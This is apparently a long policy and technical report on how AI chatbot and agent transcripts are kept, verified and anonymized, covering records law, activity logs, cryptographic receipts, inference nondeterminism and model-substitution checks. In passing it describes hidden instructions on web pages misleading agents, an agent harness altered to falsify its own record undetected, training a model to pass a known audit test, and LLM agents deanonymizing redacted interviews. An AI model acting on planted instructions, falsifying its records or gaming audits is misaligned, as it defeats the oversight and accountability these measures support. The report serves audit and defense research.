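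In this case an outsider got real transcripts from a private chatbot without a lawsuit, a leak or the developer's cooperation, though the law did not guarantee that the transcripts would exist. British law makes it an offense to destroy information to block a request already made, but an official who had cleared the history a month before the request would have had nothing to release.

In 2025, reporters from Cascade PBS and KNKX obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham in Washington State. U.S. federal law defines a record by its content and purpose, not its form, so a federal employee's prompt can be a record if it documents public business. The National Archives sets schedules for how long agencies must keep each kind of record. Its General Records Schedule 5.2 lets agencies destroy "transitory and intermediary" records when they no longer need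 them. A request to shorten an email would fit that description, but a conversation in which an official worked out whom to deny a grant should not. The official who had the conversation will often be the one who decides whether it fits.

Personal accounts are a bigger gap. A federal employee who does government business through a private messaging account must copy the messages to an official account within 20 days. But the statute defines electronic messages as a way of "communicating between individuals," and a chatbot is not an individual. An employee who uses a personal ChatGPT account for work may create federal records, but the one rule designed to get those records into government files does not clearly apply.

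### Proposals for fuller logs

Researchers have proposed records that would be more useful to an investigator than the ones these laws require. In an early proposal, *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store timestamped records of what the machine's sensors detected, its internal state, the commands it sent to its motors and, where possible, the reasons for its decisions.

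For a chatbot, the prompt, the system prompt and anything the model had looked up would replace the sensor data, and the output would replace the motor commands. Reasons are harder to record because a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to why it acted, as Anthropic found when it tested its own explanation of the Mythos 5 incident.

Aircraft recorders also have the advantage that they can overwrite anything older than about 25 hours, because people notice a crash right away. A chatbot's recorder would have to keep months of records, and it would store private conversations rather than readings such as altitude.

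In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed activity logs for agents, identifiers showing which agent took an action, and real-time monitoring to flag problems. An activity log would record an agent's inputs and outputs, including its interactions with tools and other agents. They suggested logging more detail when the stakes are higher, so an agent that moves money would have a fuller log than one that looks up train times. With an agent identifier, the Philadelphia police could have traced the false tip to an AI system.

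*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an incident into factors in the system, such as its training data; factors in the context, such as a malicious instruction hidden on a web page; and errors in the agent's processing, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the activity log, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The paper recommends that developers and deployers should retain this material and give it to investigators on request.

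If an agent deletes a customer's files, for example, the log might show that it had read a web page one minute earlier. The investigator would need the page as the agent received it, since the live version may have changed. If the log entry said only "web page opened", the investigator couldn't tell from it whether a hidden instruction on the page or a simple misunderstanding led to the deletion. None of the laws described above clearly requires a developer to keep that page.

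### Objections to logging more

Companies often object to the cost. If an agent saved a 200-kilobyte screenshot every five seconds, it would produce 144 megabytes an hour, which would cost about two cents to store for six months at ordinary cloud prices. A developer whose agents worked a million hours a day would eventually hold some 26 petabytes and pay around $600,000 a month. That is a substantial sum, but running the agents almost certainly costs far more. Searching, securing and redacting the logs would add to the bill, as OpenAI's experience with 20 million conversations suggests, and small deployers would feel these costs most.

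Security is a more serious objection, because an agent's log may contain passwords, medical records and the contents of somebody's inbox. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. Developers can remove passwords before storage, encrypt the rest and give the encryption keys to someone else. These measures help, but a stored log can still be stolen, so any retention duty should have an end date.

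Developers also say that logs would expose trade secrets, such as system prompts or the hidden steps of a model's reasoning. This is a good reason to keep raw logs off the public internet, but a poor reason to withhold them from regulators or judges, who regularly handle confidential business records. xAI has published many of Grok's system prompts since May 2025, so keeping them secret can't be essential to every developer. Character Technologies called a dead boy's last messages a trade secret, but the argument is even weaker for a user's own conversations.

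Surveillance is the hardest objection to answer. A record of everything people ask a chatbot would be among the most revealing ever made, and a duty to keep it would give governments a reason to ask for it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they propose matching the logging to the risk. This works fairly well for an agent's payments and other actions, but badly for a chatbot that only talks, because somebody may later need to prove what was said.

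### What each duty would have saved

The table applies each duty to Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 and to a private chat, deleted by the user, that contained bad health advice. It treats each duty as already in force and the company as subject to the law.

| Duty | Grok's deleted posts | A deleted private chat | How long | Who could demand the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU event logs (Articles 12, 19, 26) | Probably no record, because a general chatbot is usually not high-risk; otherwise a log, perhaps without the text | Same | At least 6 months | Authorities |
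| EU documentation (Article 18) | No posts; only design and test documents, if high-risk | No chat; same documents | 10 years | Authorities |
| EU incident reports (Article 73) | Only if high-risk and a serious incident | Only if high-risk and the company learned of serious harm | No period set for outputs | Authorities receive the report |
| EU model incidents (Article 55 and the code of practice) | Probably none | Incident file only if the company learned of serious harm | 5 years under the code | AI Office |
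| EU retention order (Article 75a) | Yes, if xAI still held the posts when the order came | Yes, if the order came before erasure and concerned a duty in the act | As ordered | AI Office |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | No | No | 5 years for redacted text under SB 53 | State officials receive incident reports |
| California employment rules | No | Only if an employer used the chat in an employment decision | 4 years | State civil rights agency; the applicant in a lawsuit |
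| Colorado's 2026 law | No | Compliance records only, if the chat fed into a covered decision | 3 years | State attorney general |
| China's log and labeling rules | A log, perhaps without the text | Same | At least 6 months | Authorities |
| Public-records law | Only if an official had prompted Grok for work | Only if an official had the chat for work and a copy survived | Depends on the type of record | Anyone who files a request, subject to exemptions |
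| Activity logs (proposed, not law) | Yes, with the prompts | Yes, if the law covered chatbots that only talk | Not fixed | Incident investigators |

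## Cryptographic commitments to transcripts: how they work and what prototypes show

A law can make a company keep a transcript, but the company could still edit it before a court sees it. If the company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the transcript soon after the conversation, later edits become detectable. Commitments are well understood and take little computation, but it is hard to ensure that every conversation gets one.

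### How a commitment works

A commitment relies on a hash function, which computes a file's fingerprint, or hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from those bytes.

To commit to a transcript m, the company picks a long random number r, called a salt, and computes

C = H(r‖m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The company publishes C and keeps r and m private. To open the commitment later, it hands over r and m, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with C.

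A good commitment is hiding, meaning that C reveals nothing about m, and the salt is there to ensure this. Suppose someone asks a chatbot a short, common question about a disease and gets a stock answer. Without a salt, an insurer could hash a few thousand likely conversations and look for a match. With a random 32-byte salt, the insurer would also have to guess which of 2^256 possible values was used.

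A good commitment is also binding, meaning the company can't find another transcript that fits the same C. To cheat, it would need a harmless transcript with the same hash as the real one. For SHA-256, the best known general method of finding two inputs with the same hash takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

The check works only on the exact text, so both sides have to agree on a transcript format, which should include the model version and the time. A company that wants to keep its system prompt secret can put a separate commitment to the prompt inside the transcript and open it only for a judge. If OpenAI had committed to the bromide patient's chat and he had kept the file and the salt, his doctors could have proved what he read.

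### One published value for a billion transcripts

A commitment is useful only if the company can't quietly replace it. One safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6.

A company that controls the whole hash chain could edit one entry and recompute every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an access-control system for AI agents, notes that others can detect this only by comparing the chain with a hash stored elsewhere. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linked timestamps in 1991. In 1995 their company, Surety, began printing a weekly hash in the classified pages of The New York Times, where nobody could change it later.

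A Merkle tree lets someone check one entry without working through millions of others, as a long chain can require. Suppose a company has four transcripts with commitments a, b, c and d. It computes H(a‖b) and H(c‖d), then hashes those two results together to get a single value, the root. To prove that c is in the tree, the company supplies d and H(a‖b), which together are called an inclusion proof. The checker hashes c with d, hashes H(a‖b) with the result, and compares the outcome with the published root.

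Doubling the number of transcripts adds one hash to the proof for each transcript. With about a billion transcripts (2^30), each proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes in total. A developer with a billion conversations a day could publish one 32-byte root every night and later use less than a kilobyte of hashes to prove that any given conversation was in that day's tree. The salts would take up about 32 gigabytes a day, compared with 10 terabytes for the transcripts if each were 10 kilobytes long.

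### What a commitment can't do

If the company and the user both delete a transcript, no one can recover it from the 32-byte commitment, which proves only that some record existed by a certain date.

A commitment also cannot prove that a record was accurate when the company entered it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with aider, a program that runs an AI agent and records what the agent does. They added a hash chain to aider and made the program falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the false record after the program wrote it.

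Timing limits this kind of cheating. A company that publishes a root every night has less than a day to alter a transcript, and it usually won't know yet which conversations will end up in court.

Omission is harder to deal with, because if a company never logs a chat, its chain and tree are still valid. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can't establish that a log is complete if the audited party decides what to log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

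Omissions can also be accidental. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used agent program, and found tool calls missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model sent several calls at once, the program rejected them without recording the calls or the rejection. In tests reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a log silently lost 9.66% of its entries when two processes wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did.

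Dai and colleagues found that a second record, kept outside the agent program, made alterations much easier to detect. Their test environment kept its own ledger of what passed between the program and the model. Comparing this ledger with the program's record exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms in 84 clean records. In a related test, the best AI model noticed about half of the alterations when reading only the program's record.

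### Receipts and witnesses

The user is the obvious person to keep a second record of a chat. A receipt, given to the user with an output, is a signed statement that the company has entered the output in a log. It could contain the commitment, the salt, the time, a sequence number and the company's digital signature, which anyone can check but only the company can produce. If the chat is missing from that night's tree, the receipt proves that the company broke its promise.

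Sequence numbers help reveal gaps. If a user has receipts numbered 1 to 212 and the company gives a court only 211 chats, one is missing. This could have helped in the Adams case, where the estate has only the parts of Stein-Erik Soelberg's chats that he chose to film. With receipts from his phone, a judge could check whether OpenAI had handed over every numbered chat. The receipts would not show what ChatGPT wrote, and they would not help detect a missing chat that never got a number.

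A dishonest company could also keep two trees and show the user the one that includes the chat and a court the one that doesn't. Independent witnesses can prevent this. A university, a regulator and a rival company, for instance, could each sign only one root for each day, and a court would accept only a root with enough of these signatures. The witnesses never see a transcript, so they don't put anyone's privacy at risk.

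### How many random checks it takes

Outsiders can test a whole log by collecting receipts at random and asking the company for the inclusion proofs. If the company has left out a share f of the chats for which it issued receipts, the chance that k random checks all find nothing is (1 − f)^k, as with the sampled ballots in an election audit. The chance of catching at least one omission is therefore

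1 − (1 − f)^k

The table applies this formula to a log that should contain a billion chats.

| Chats left out | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 3 million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million (f = 1%) | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 million (f = 0.1%) | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 (f = 0.0001%) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | 0.3% |

A few thousand checks would probably expose a company that routinely drops one chat in a thousand, but they are very unlikely to catch one that drops a single chat to avoid losing a lawsuit. The formula also assumes that the company publishes its root before it learns which receipts the auditors will choose. Election officials fix their list of ballots before an audit for the same reason.

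Anyone who holds the receipt for a missing chat can expose the omission with one check, so the best defense against targeted omission is software that checks every receipt automatically. Someone other than the AI developer should make this software, since the developer's own app could skip the check. The software should also warn the user whenever an answer comes without a receipt, because later checks can't detect the omission of a chat that has no receipt.

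### Earlier uses of the idea

The largest working system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, protects web browsing. A browser trusts a website because an organization called a certificate authority has vouched for it in a small file, the certificate. Google engineers designed the system after an intruder obtained fraudulent certificates for Google's sites from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, in 2011. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, which serves as a receipt, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack these promises. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request. The system now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

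This would be hard to copy directly for chatbots. Certificates are public, so anyone can look for suspicious ones, but nobody should be able to browse other people's chats. Browser makers were also able to force certificate authorities to take part, but no one has similar power over AI developers.

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel presented PeerReview, a system for computers that exchange messages, in 2007. Each computer signs its messages and keeps a hash chain of everything it sends and receives, so it can't deny sending a message that another computer holds. Other computers act as witnesses, replaying the log on a correct copy of the software to check whether the behavior matches. Replay only works if the software always responds to the same input in the same way, and hosted language models often don't.

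*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) applied commitments to decisions by governments and companies. An agency would commit to its decision rule before using it, and could then prove that it had applied the same rule to a particular applicant. It would use a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. One of the paper's examples was the US visa lottery, where applicants have to trust that officials ran the draw properly. Such a proof shows that the agency followed its rule, but the rule could still be unfair.

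### A log for chats that branch and disappear

Most older logs were built for records that only accumulate, but chatbot users also edit their questions, ask for new answers, delete chats and switch between devices. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a log designed to allow for all of these actions.

The system hashes each question and answer together with the model settings, any uploaded files, the time and the hash of the previous exchange. If the user asks for a different answer, the chain splits and the log keeps both branches. The system combines the ends of the branches into one root per conversation, and the conversation roots into one root per account. The user's device and the company's server both sign the account root, so neither the user nor the company can later deny having accepted it.

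Xing and colleagues assume that either the user or the company may cheat. A user might show only a misleading part of a chat or deny something they had confirmed. A company might alter records, tamper with a share link or show different histories to a user's phone and laptop. The devices compare their signed account roots after syncing to detect differing histories.

When a user shares selected exchanges, the system puts them into a new chain that both sides sign. The recipient can check this chain without relying on the company's website. The signatures prove that nobody changed the selection afterward, but not that the user selected fairly.

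A prototype written in Python passed all the planned security tests, including tests with changed and missing exchanges in shared chats. In an account with 100 conversations, ordinary updates took about 7 milliseconds, and merging changes from several devices took 18.5 milliseconds. With a more realistic 21 kilobytes of content per exchange, but only 20 conversations, updates took about 9 milliseconds and merging took 58 milliseconds. The hashes, signatures and related data came to 0.9% of the size of the conversations.

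Users would hardly notice such delays, although the timings exclude network delay and the model's response time. The largest test account had 500 exchanges, so it is unclear how the system would perform with millions of users. The security analysis doesn't cover collusion. In one place it also assumes that participants follow the protocol, which seems to conflict with a threat model in which both sides may cheat. The design also doesn't cover replacing a stolen signing key, which would be a serious problem in a consumer product.

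### Requests that pass through other companies

Many people reach a model through a reseller or a business that adds its own instructions. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. In that audit, 45.83% of the tested endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. A customer of such a service could have a perfect transcript and still not know which model produced it.

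AEX adds a signed statement to each response with hashes of the request and the output, so the customer can prove that this answer was a reply to this question. A company in between that changes the request or the output must sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one. If a shop's filter removed a safety warning from an answer, the signatures could identify the shop as the company that changed it. When an answer arrives in pieces, a hash chain makes missing or reordered pieces detectable.

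AEX protects against tampering between the signer and the customer, but not against a dishonest signer. It doesn't prove which model ran or rule out a hidden system prompt. For example, Grok's responses could have carried valid AEX signatures without revealing its instruction to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims.

Guan tested a prototype on one computer, with a simulator in place of a language model. The prototype passed all 60 automated tests, and checking a response typically took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. The random number that prevents guessing is optional. If a customer left it out, someone who obtained a leaked statement could guess a short question.

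In AEX, the signed response is the receipt, and it remains valid after the company deletes its own copy. Customers can insist on a signature and treat an unsigned answer as an error, but AEX has no public log, and outsiders cannot count the unsigned answers.

### Checking which model gave the answer

A company could keep an accurate transcript and still run a cheaper model than the customer paid for. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for auditors to detect this without seeing the model.

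The company first publishes a commitment to its model. With every answer, it also commits to the logits, the scores the model gave to possible next tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). An auditor sends questions as an ordinary customer and reveals its identity only after getting the answers. The company must then prove how much the committed scores differ from those the committed model would produce. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers, but a different model usually produces much larger ones.

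Guo and colleagues assume that a company cheats on at least 10% of requests to save money. If the check recognizes only 1% of dishonest answers, each audit has a 0.1% chance of catching the company. About 3,000 audits would then give a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

Tests of one prototype used four open models and 1,500 questions. When a smaller model replaced the right one, the check detected the swap in 42% to 99% of answers, depending on the model and the type of question. When the right model ran with less precise arithmetic, the check detected the change in 1.3% to 10.3% of answers. The commitments slowed the service by 1% or less. Proving an audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, which is practical only because audits are rare.

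Guo and colleagues' system has to store about 1 kilobyte per token, which would be 500 terabytes a day for a billion daily answers of 500 tokens each. The company can delete this data after a deadline if nobody has asked for an audit, so a family that connected a death with a chatbot months later would probably be too late. The method also isn't meant to catch a company that switched models for one customer.

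A valid proof about a committed model can still mislead people. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied schemes in which a company commits to a model and proves that the model passes a test, such as one for accuracy or fairness. If the company knows the test data beforehand, it can prepare its training data so that the model does well on the test and badly elsewhere. One model in their experiments scored over 99% on the test but less than 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

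The cryptography worked as intended in these attacks. The commitment could show that customers were getting the model that had passed the test, but passing meant very little. Luck and colleagues recommend testing on fresh data independent of the model and its training data. Auditors who send test questions to a chatbot need similar care, because a company that knew the questions in advance could train the chatbot to answer them well.

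### Records of what agents did

When an agent acts on another organization's system, that organization can provide a second record of what the agent did. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent contacts sign a receipt for the request, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a log that independent witnesses also sign. If the Philadelphia police website had done this, Anthropic would have had a signed record of the false tip from outside its own systems, perhaps long before it searched its test logs.

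The receipts contain hashes of the request and response, so somebody still has to keep the text. Figuera also concedes that services have no reason to issue receipts today, and the design gives no protection if every service colludes with the agent's operator.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) deals with groups of agents, including robots, that give each other instructions. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and a recorder gathers the messages from each period into a Merkle tree. If a robot arm reports that it moved a crate because of message 17, investigators can tell if message 17 is missing.

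Du and Chen assume an attacker who may control some of the agents, forge messages and delete entries. They also assume that nobody steals a signing key, that agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and that investigators can re-run the system exactly. Exact re-runs aren't possible with most hosted models, so the results become statistical.

In simulated accidents, Du and Chen added forged messages to the signed record and to an unsigned copy. The forgeries framed an innocent agent in all 450 tests of the unsigned copy but changed nothing in the signed record. Deleting messages made the findings less precise, though the system flagged every deletion. When 31% of the coordination took place off the record, the system couldn't trace some of the responsibility, but it didn't blame anyone wrongly. Du and Chen modeled their accidents on 42 public reports and haven't yet tested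 the system on physical robots or in commercial use.

### Deleting a chat from a committed log

A log that nobody can edit might seem incompatible with a delete button. But a company can erase the text and the salt and leave the commitment in place. The tree remains valid because the company built it from the commitments. The salt has to go as well, including from backups, since anyone who had it could hash likely conversations until one matched. (Whether the leftover commitment is still personal data is a legal question.)

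*aiAuthZ* describes a similar method, in which the system erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the entries and records the erasure in the chain. VCT replaces the root of a deleted conversation with a new hash, computed from the old root, a deletion label and the time. This proves that a deletion took place, but the company still decides, within the law, whether to destroy the text or only hide it.

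What anyone can prove after the company has erased its copy depends on what the user kept.

| What the user kept | What the user can prove |
|---|---|
| The transcript, the salt and the signed receipt | That the company committed to exactly this text by the date of the receipt |
| The transcript and the receipt, but not the salt | That the company logged a chat, but not that it was this one |
| The receipt and the salt, but not the transcript | That the company logged a chat, but not what it contained |
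| Nothing | Nothing; the company can still show that some record existed |

A user who kept everything can convince a court without the company's help. The company benefits too, because if a user changes even one word to make an answer look worse, the hash will no longer match. If every AI Overview had come with a receipt, readers could have asked for the receipts for the screenshots that Google called fake.

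Receipts also create a risk for users. A person whose private chat leaks can usually claim that the screenshot is forged. But if their phone holds a signed receipt, an abusive partner or a hostile government could use it to prove that the chat was real. Apps should therefore let users delete their receipts as easily as their chats.

### Why developers don't issue receipts

No major developer appears to offer receipts for ordinary chats. Xing and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that existing platforms have no reliable way to verify what a model wrote, in what context and when. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Several small projects do sign receipts for agents' actions, but in most of those that Figuera lists, the signing key belongs to the agent, its platform or its operator.

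Judging by the prototypes, developers' incentives seem to be a bigger obstacle to receipts than the computation required. A customer can use a receipt as evidence against the developer, so the first company to offer receipts would take on a risk that its rivals avoid. The EU's AI Act probably won't change these incentives. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that Article 12 requires logging but doesn't specify who must write the records, so a log that only the developer writes could satisfy it. Business customers could ask for receipts in their contracts, as they already do for zero data retention, but people who use the free version of a chatbot don't have that bargaining power.

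## Experiments on re-running models and on anonymizing logs

Experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026, give little support to two claims, either of which would let developers safely delete much more if it were true. The first is that nobody needs to store an output, because anyone who wants to know what a model wrote can ask it the same question again. The second is that developers can keep transcripts for years without harming anyone if they first remove the details that identify people.

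### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word fragment) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "avoid" has a 70% chance and "try" has 30%, about three in ten people who ask the same question will get "try", and the rest of their answer may differ too. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favors likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

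Re-running a model on the same prompt doesn't always reproduce the original output, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test with Qwen3-235B, a model that anyone can download. The company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City."

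The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits of each number. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, so a person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

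Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order stayed the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar success with SGLang, a program for serving models. One prompt produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode, but only one in deterministic mode. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that SGLang's deterministic mode was about 34% slower.

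The slowdown is harder to justify when only one customer needs a repeatable answer. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which making one of 11 requests deterministic forced the server to use slower calculations for all 11, reducing total speed by 56%. Newer systems such as *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) reduce the slowdown by controlling how the server groups requests, and *BlockLock* provides repeatable answers only for the requests that need them. But *BlockLock*, from November 2026, also notes that current serving systems do not provide reproducibility. Turning on a deterministic mode now would not recover an answer that a server generated without it last year.

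This affects how a court should treat a failed attempt to reproduce an answer. Suppose a user's genuine screenshot contained the wording "New York City" and the company re-ran the prompt ten times to check it. At the rate found in the Feynman test, there is a 92% chance (0.992^10) that none of the ten runs would produce that wording.

Re-running a prompt many times is a good way to estimate how often a model gives a certain answer, but the physicians in the bromide case could not have used it to find out what their patient had read.

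### Models that change or disappear

Recovering a deleted output by re-running the prompt also requires access to the same version of the model. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%, though the product name stayed the same.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) later monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses to which other companies' software sends prompts, by sending each a tiny request every hour for more than four months. By tracking the probabilities of a single token, the study found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three of the changes affected models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be downloaded. Customers might expect such models to be stable. Two providers replied that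 they couldn't share details, and one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

The other 160 endpoints showed no detectable change, so re-running a prompt a few weeks later will often reach the same model. The method also needs probabilities that most providers don't reveal. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the outputs and tests it on 131 endpoints.

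Other tests try to identify the model behind an endpoint. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that didn't statistically match those from the official weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked two such tests on known models. One raised false alarms 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, while the other raised false alarms 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67%. Both tests send new questions, so they can help identify the model a service runs today but not the one that answered a user last year.

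Developers also retire models altogether. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It still withdraws old models from public use, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs."

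The promise is valuable for preserving evidence, although Anthropic made it for other reasons, including research and the possible welfare of the models. Anthropic didn't mention preserving the system prompts, filters or serving software that also shaped each answer, and it gave outsiders no right to run a retired model. An injured user would probably need a court order or Anthropic's voluntary cooperation to have one run.

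### Checking whether a model could have written a stored output

If both the transcript and the weights survive, an investigator can test whether the model plausibly wrote the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that relies on the seed, a number that lets anyone repeat the software's random choices, as it does in an election audit.

At each step, the software adds noise derived from the seed to the model's score for each possible token, then picks the token with the highest total. A checker feeds the prompt and the recorded output through the same model and computes

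d = max(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T·gₜ)

where ℓᵢ is the score for token i, gᵢ is its noise, T is the temperature and t is the token in the record. The first term is the winning total and the second is the recorded token's total. If the record contains the winner, d is zero. Rounding causes a few small gaps, but many large ones mean that the output came from a different model or different settings, or that someone changed the text.

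In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When given 300 tokens from a full model and 300 from one compressed to save money, the method ranked the compressed model's batch as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. It was less reliable for small deviations when the company and the checker used different chips. In that setting, it did not reliably detect an increase in one model's temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

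The checker needs the exact prompt and output, the weights, their numerical precision, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the seed. The company also has to fix the seed before a dispute. Otherwise it could try different seeds until the model produced a harmless answer, which would pass the test. Including the seed in a commitment, along with the transcript, would prevent this.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes another approach, in which the company stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values as the model generates each answer. The fingerprints use 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. For a billion daily answers of 500 tokens each, that is about 4 terabytes a day, compared with 500 terabytes for the committed logits in Guo and colleagues' system. In *TOPLOC*'s tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms.

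Karvonen and colleagues dispute that result for precision, writing that *TOPLOC*'s single threshold misses small deviations such as compression. They also point out that a dishonest company could write any text, run it through the model, and store a valid fingerprint. This flaw is more serious for anyone using *TOPLOC* as evidence, because the fingerprint proves that the text matches the internal values but not that the model generated the text.

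Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation would be stronger, but they remain very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) makes cryptographic proofs practical for a model with 70 billion parameters by covering only randomly chosen pieces of the computation. At the setting measured, this method would catch a single bad piece 1.86% of the time.

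Anyone who checks an output by re-running the model needs its weights. If the weights are secret, as with the models behind ChatGPT, only the developer or someone it gives access to can do the check.

### How language models identify people in de-identified text

The second claim is about privacy. De-identification tools usually look for names, phone numbers and similar details but leave in ordinary facts such as a person's job, hobby or last project. A patient investigator could always combine such facts to identify someone, and language models with web search can now do it cheaply.

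Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each person's posts, removed directly identifying details, and gave the result to an AI agent. The agent correctly named 226 people (67% recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had never hidden their identities, so they were easier to find than most people would be.

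The same researchers then tested the agent on real interviews that Anthropic had redacted and published, in which scientists described how they used AI. Among 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent identified nine, and it gave two other names that appeared to be wrong. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later examined all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, most of them with people who weren't scientists. They found 43 matches they could verify, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows who the participants were, so the number of people a model could identify may be higher.

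Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best of 15 model setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. Among answers that the models rated as high-confidence, the six strongest setups were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could discard most wrong guesses without checking them. Three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% of the people without web search, because they had learned about those people in training. The subjects had public web pages, so these rates would overstate the risk to someone with little online presence.

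In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) used more than 175,000 real conversations to test whether a company could match an anonymous chat to a user it already knew. They converted each chat into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looked for the closest known chat. They correctly matched at least one conversation for about 10% of WildChat users and 50% to 75% of programmers using coding agents. They set the test so that it wrongly matched at most 10% of the people who weren't in the known set.

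The figure for programmers comes from only about 30 people. The 10% for WildChat is more reliable, and random guessing would have matched 1% at most. Matching two chats to the same user doesn't reveal a name, but a developer has names for its account holders. If it keeps de-identified copies of deleted chats alongside ordinary accounts, as several developers' policies allow, the developer or a hacker who stole both may be able to link some of those chats to their account holders.

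*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also reports one confirmed case with ChatGPT logs, though a single case can't show how often such identification succeeds. An agent combined a location, a research topic and some career dates from masked conversations, and correctly named a member of the researchers' own group. The researchers could confirm the answer because at most 12 members of the group could have written the logs.

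### What better redaction costs

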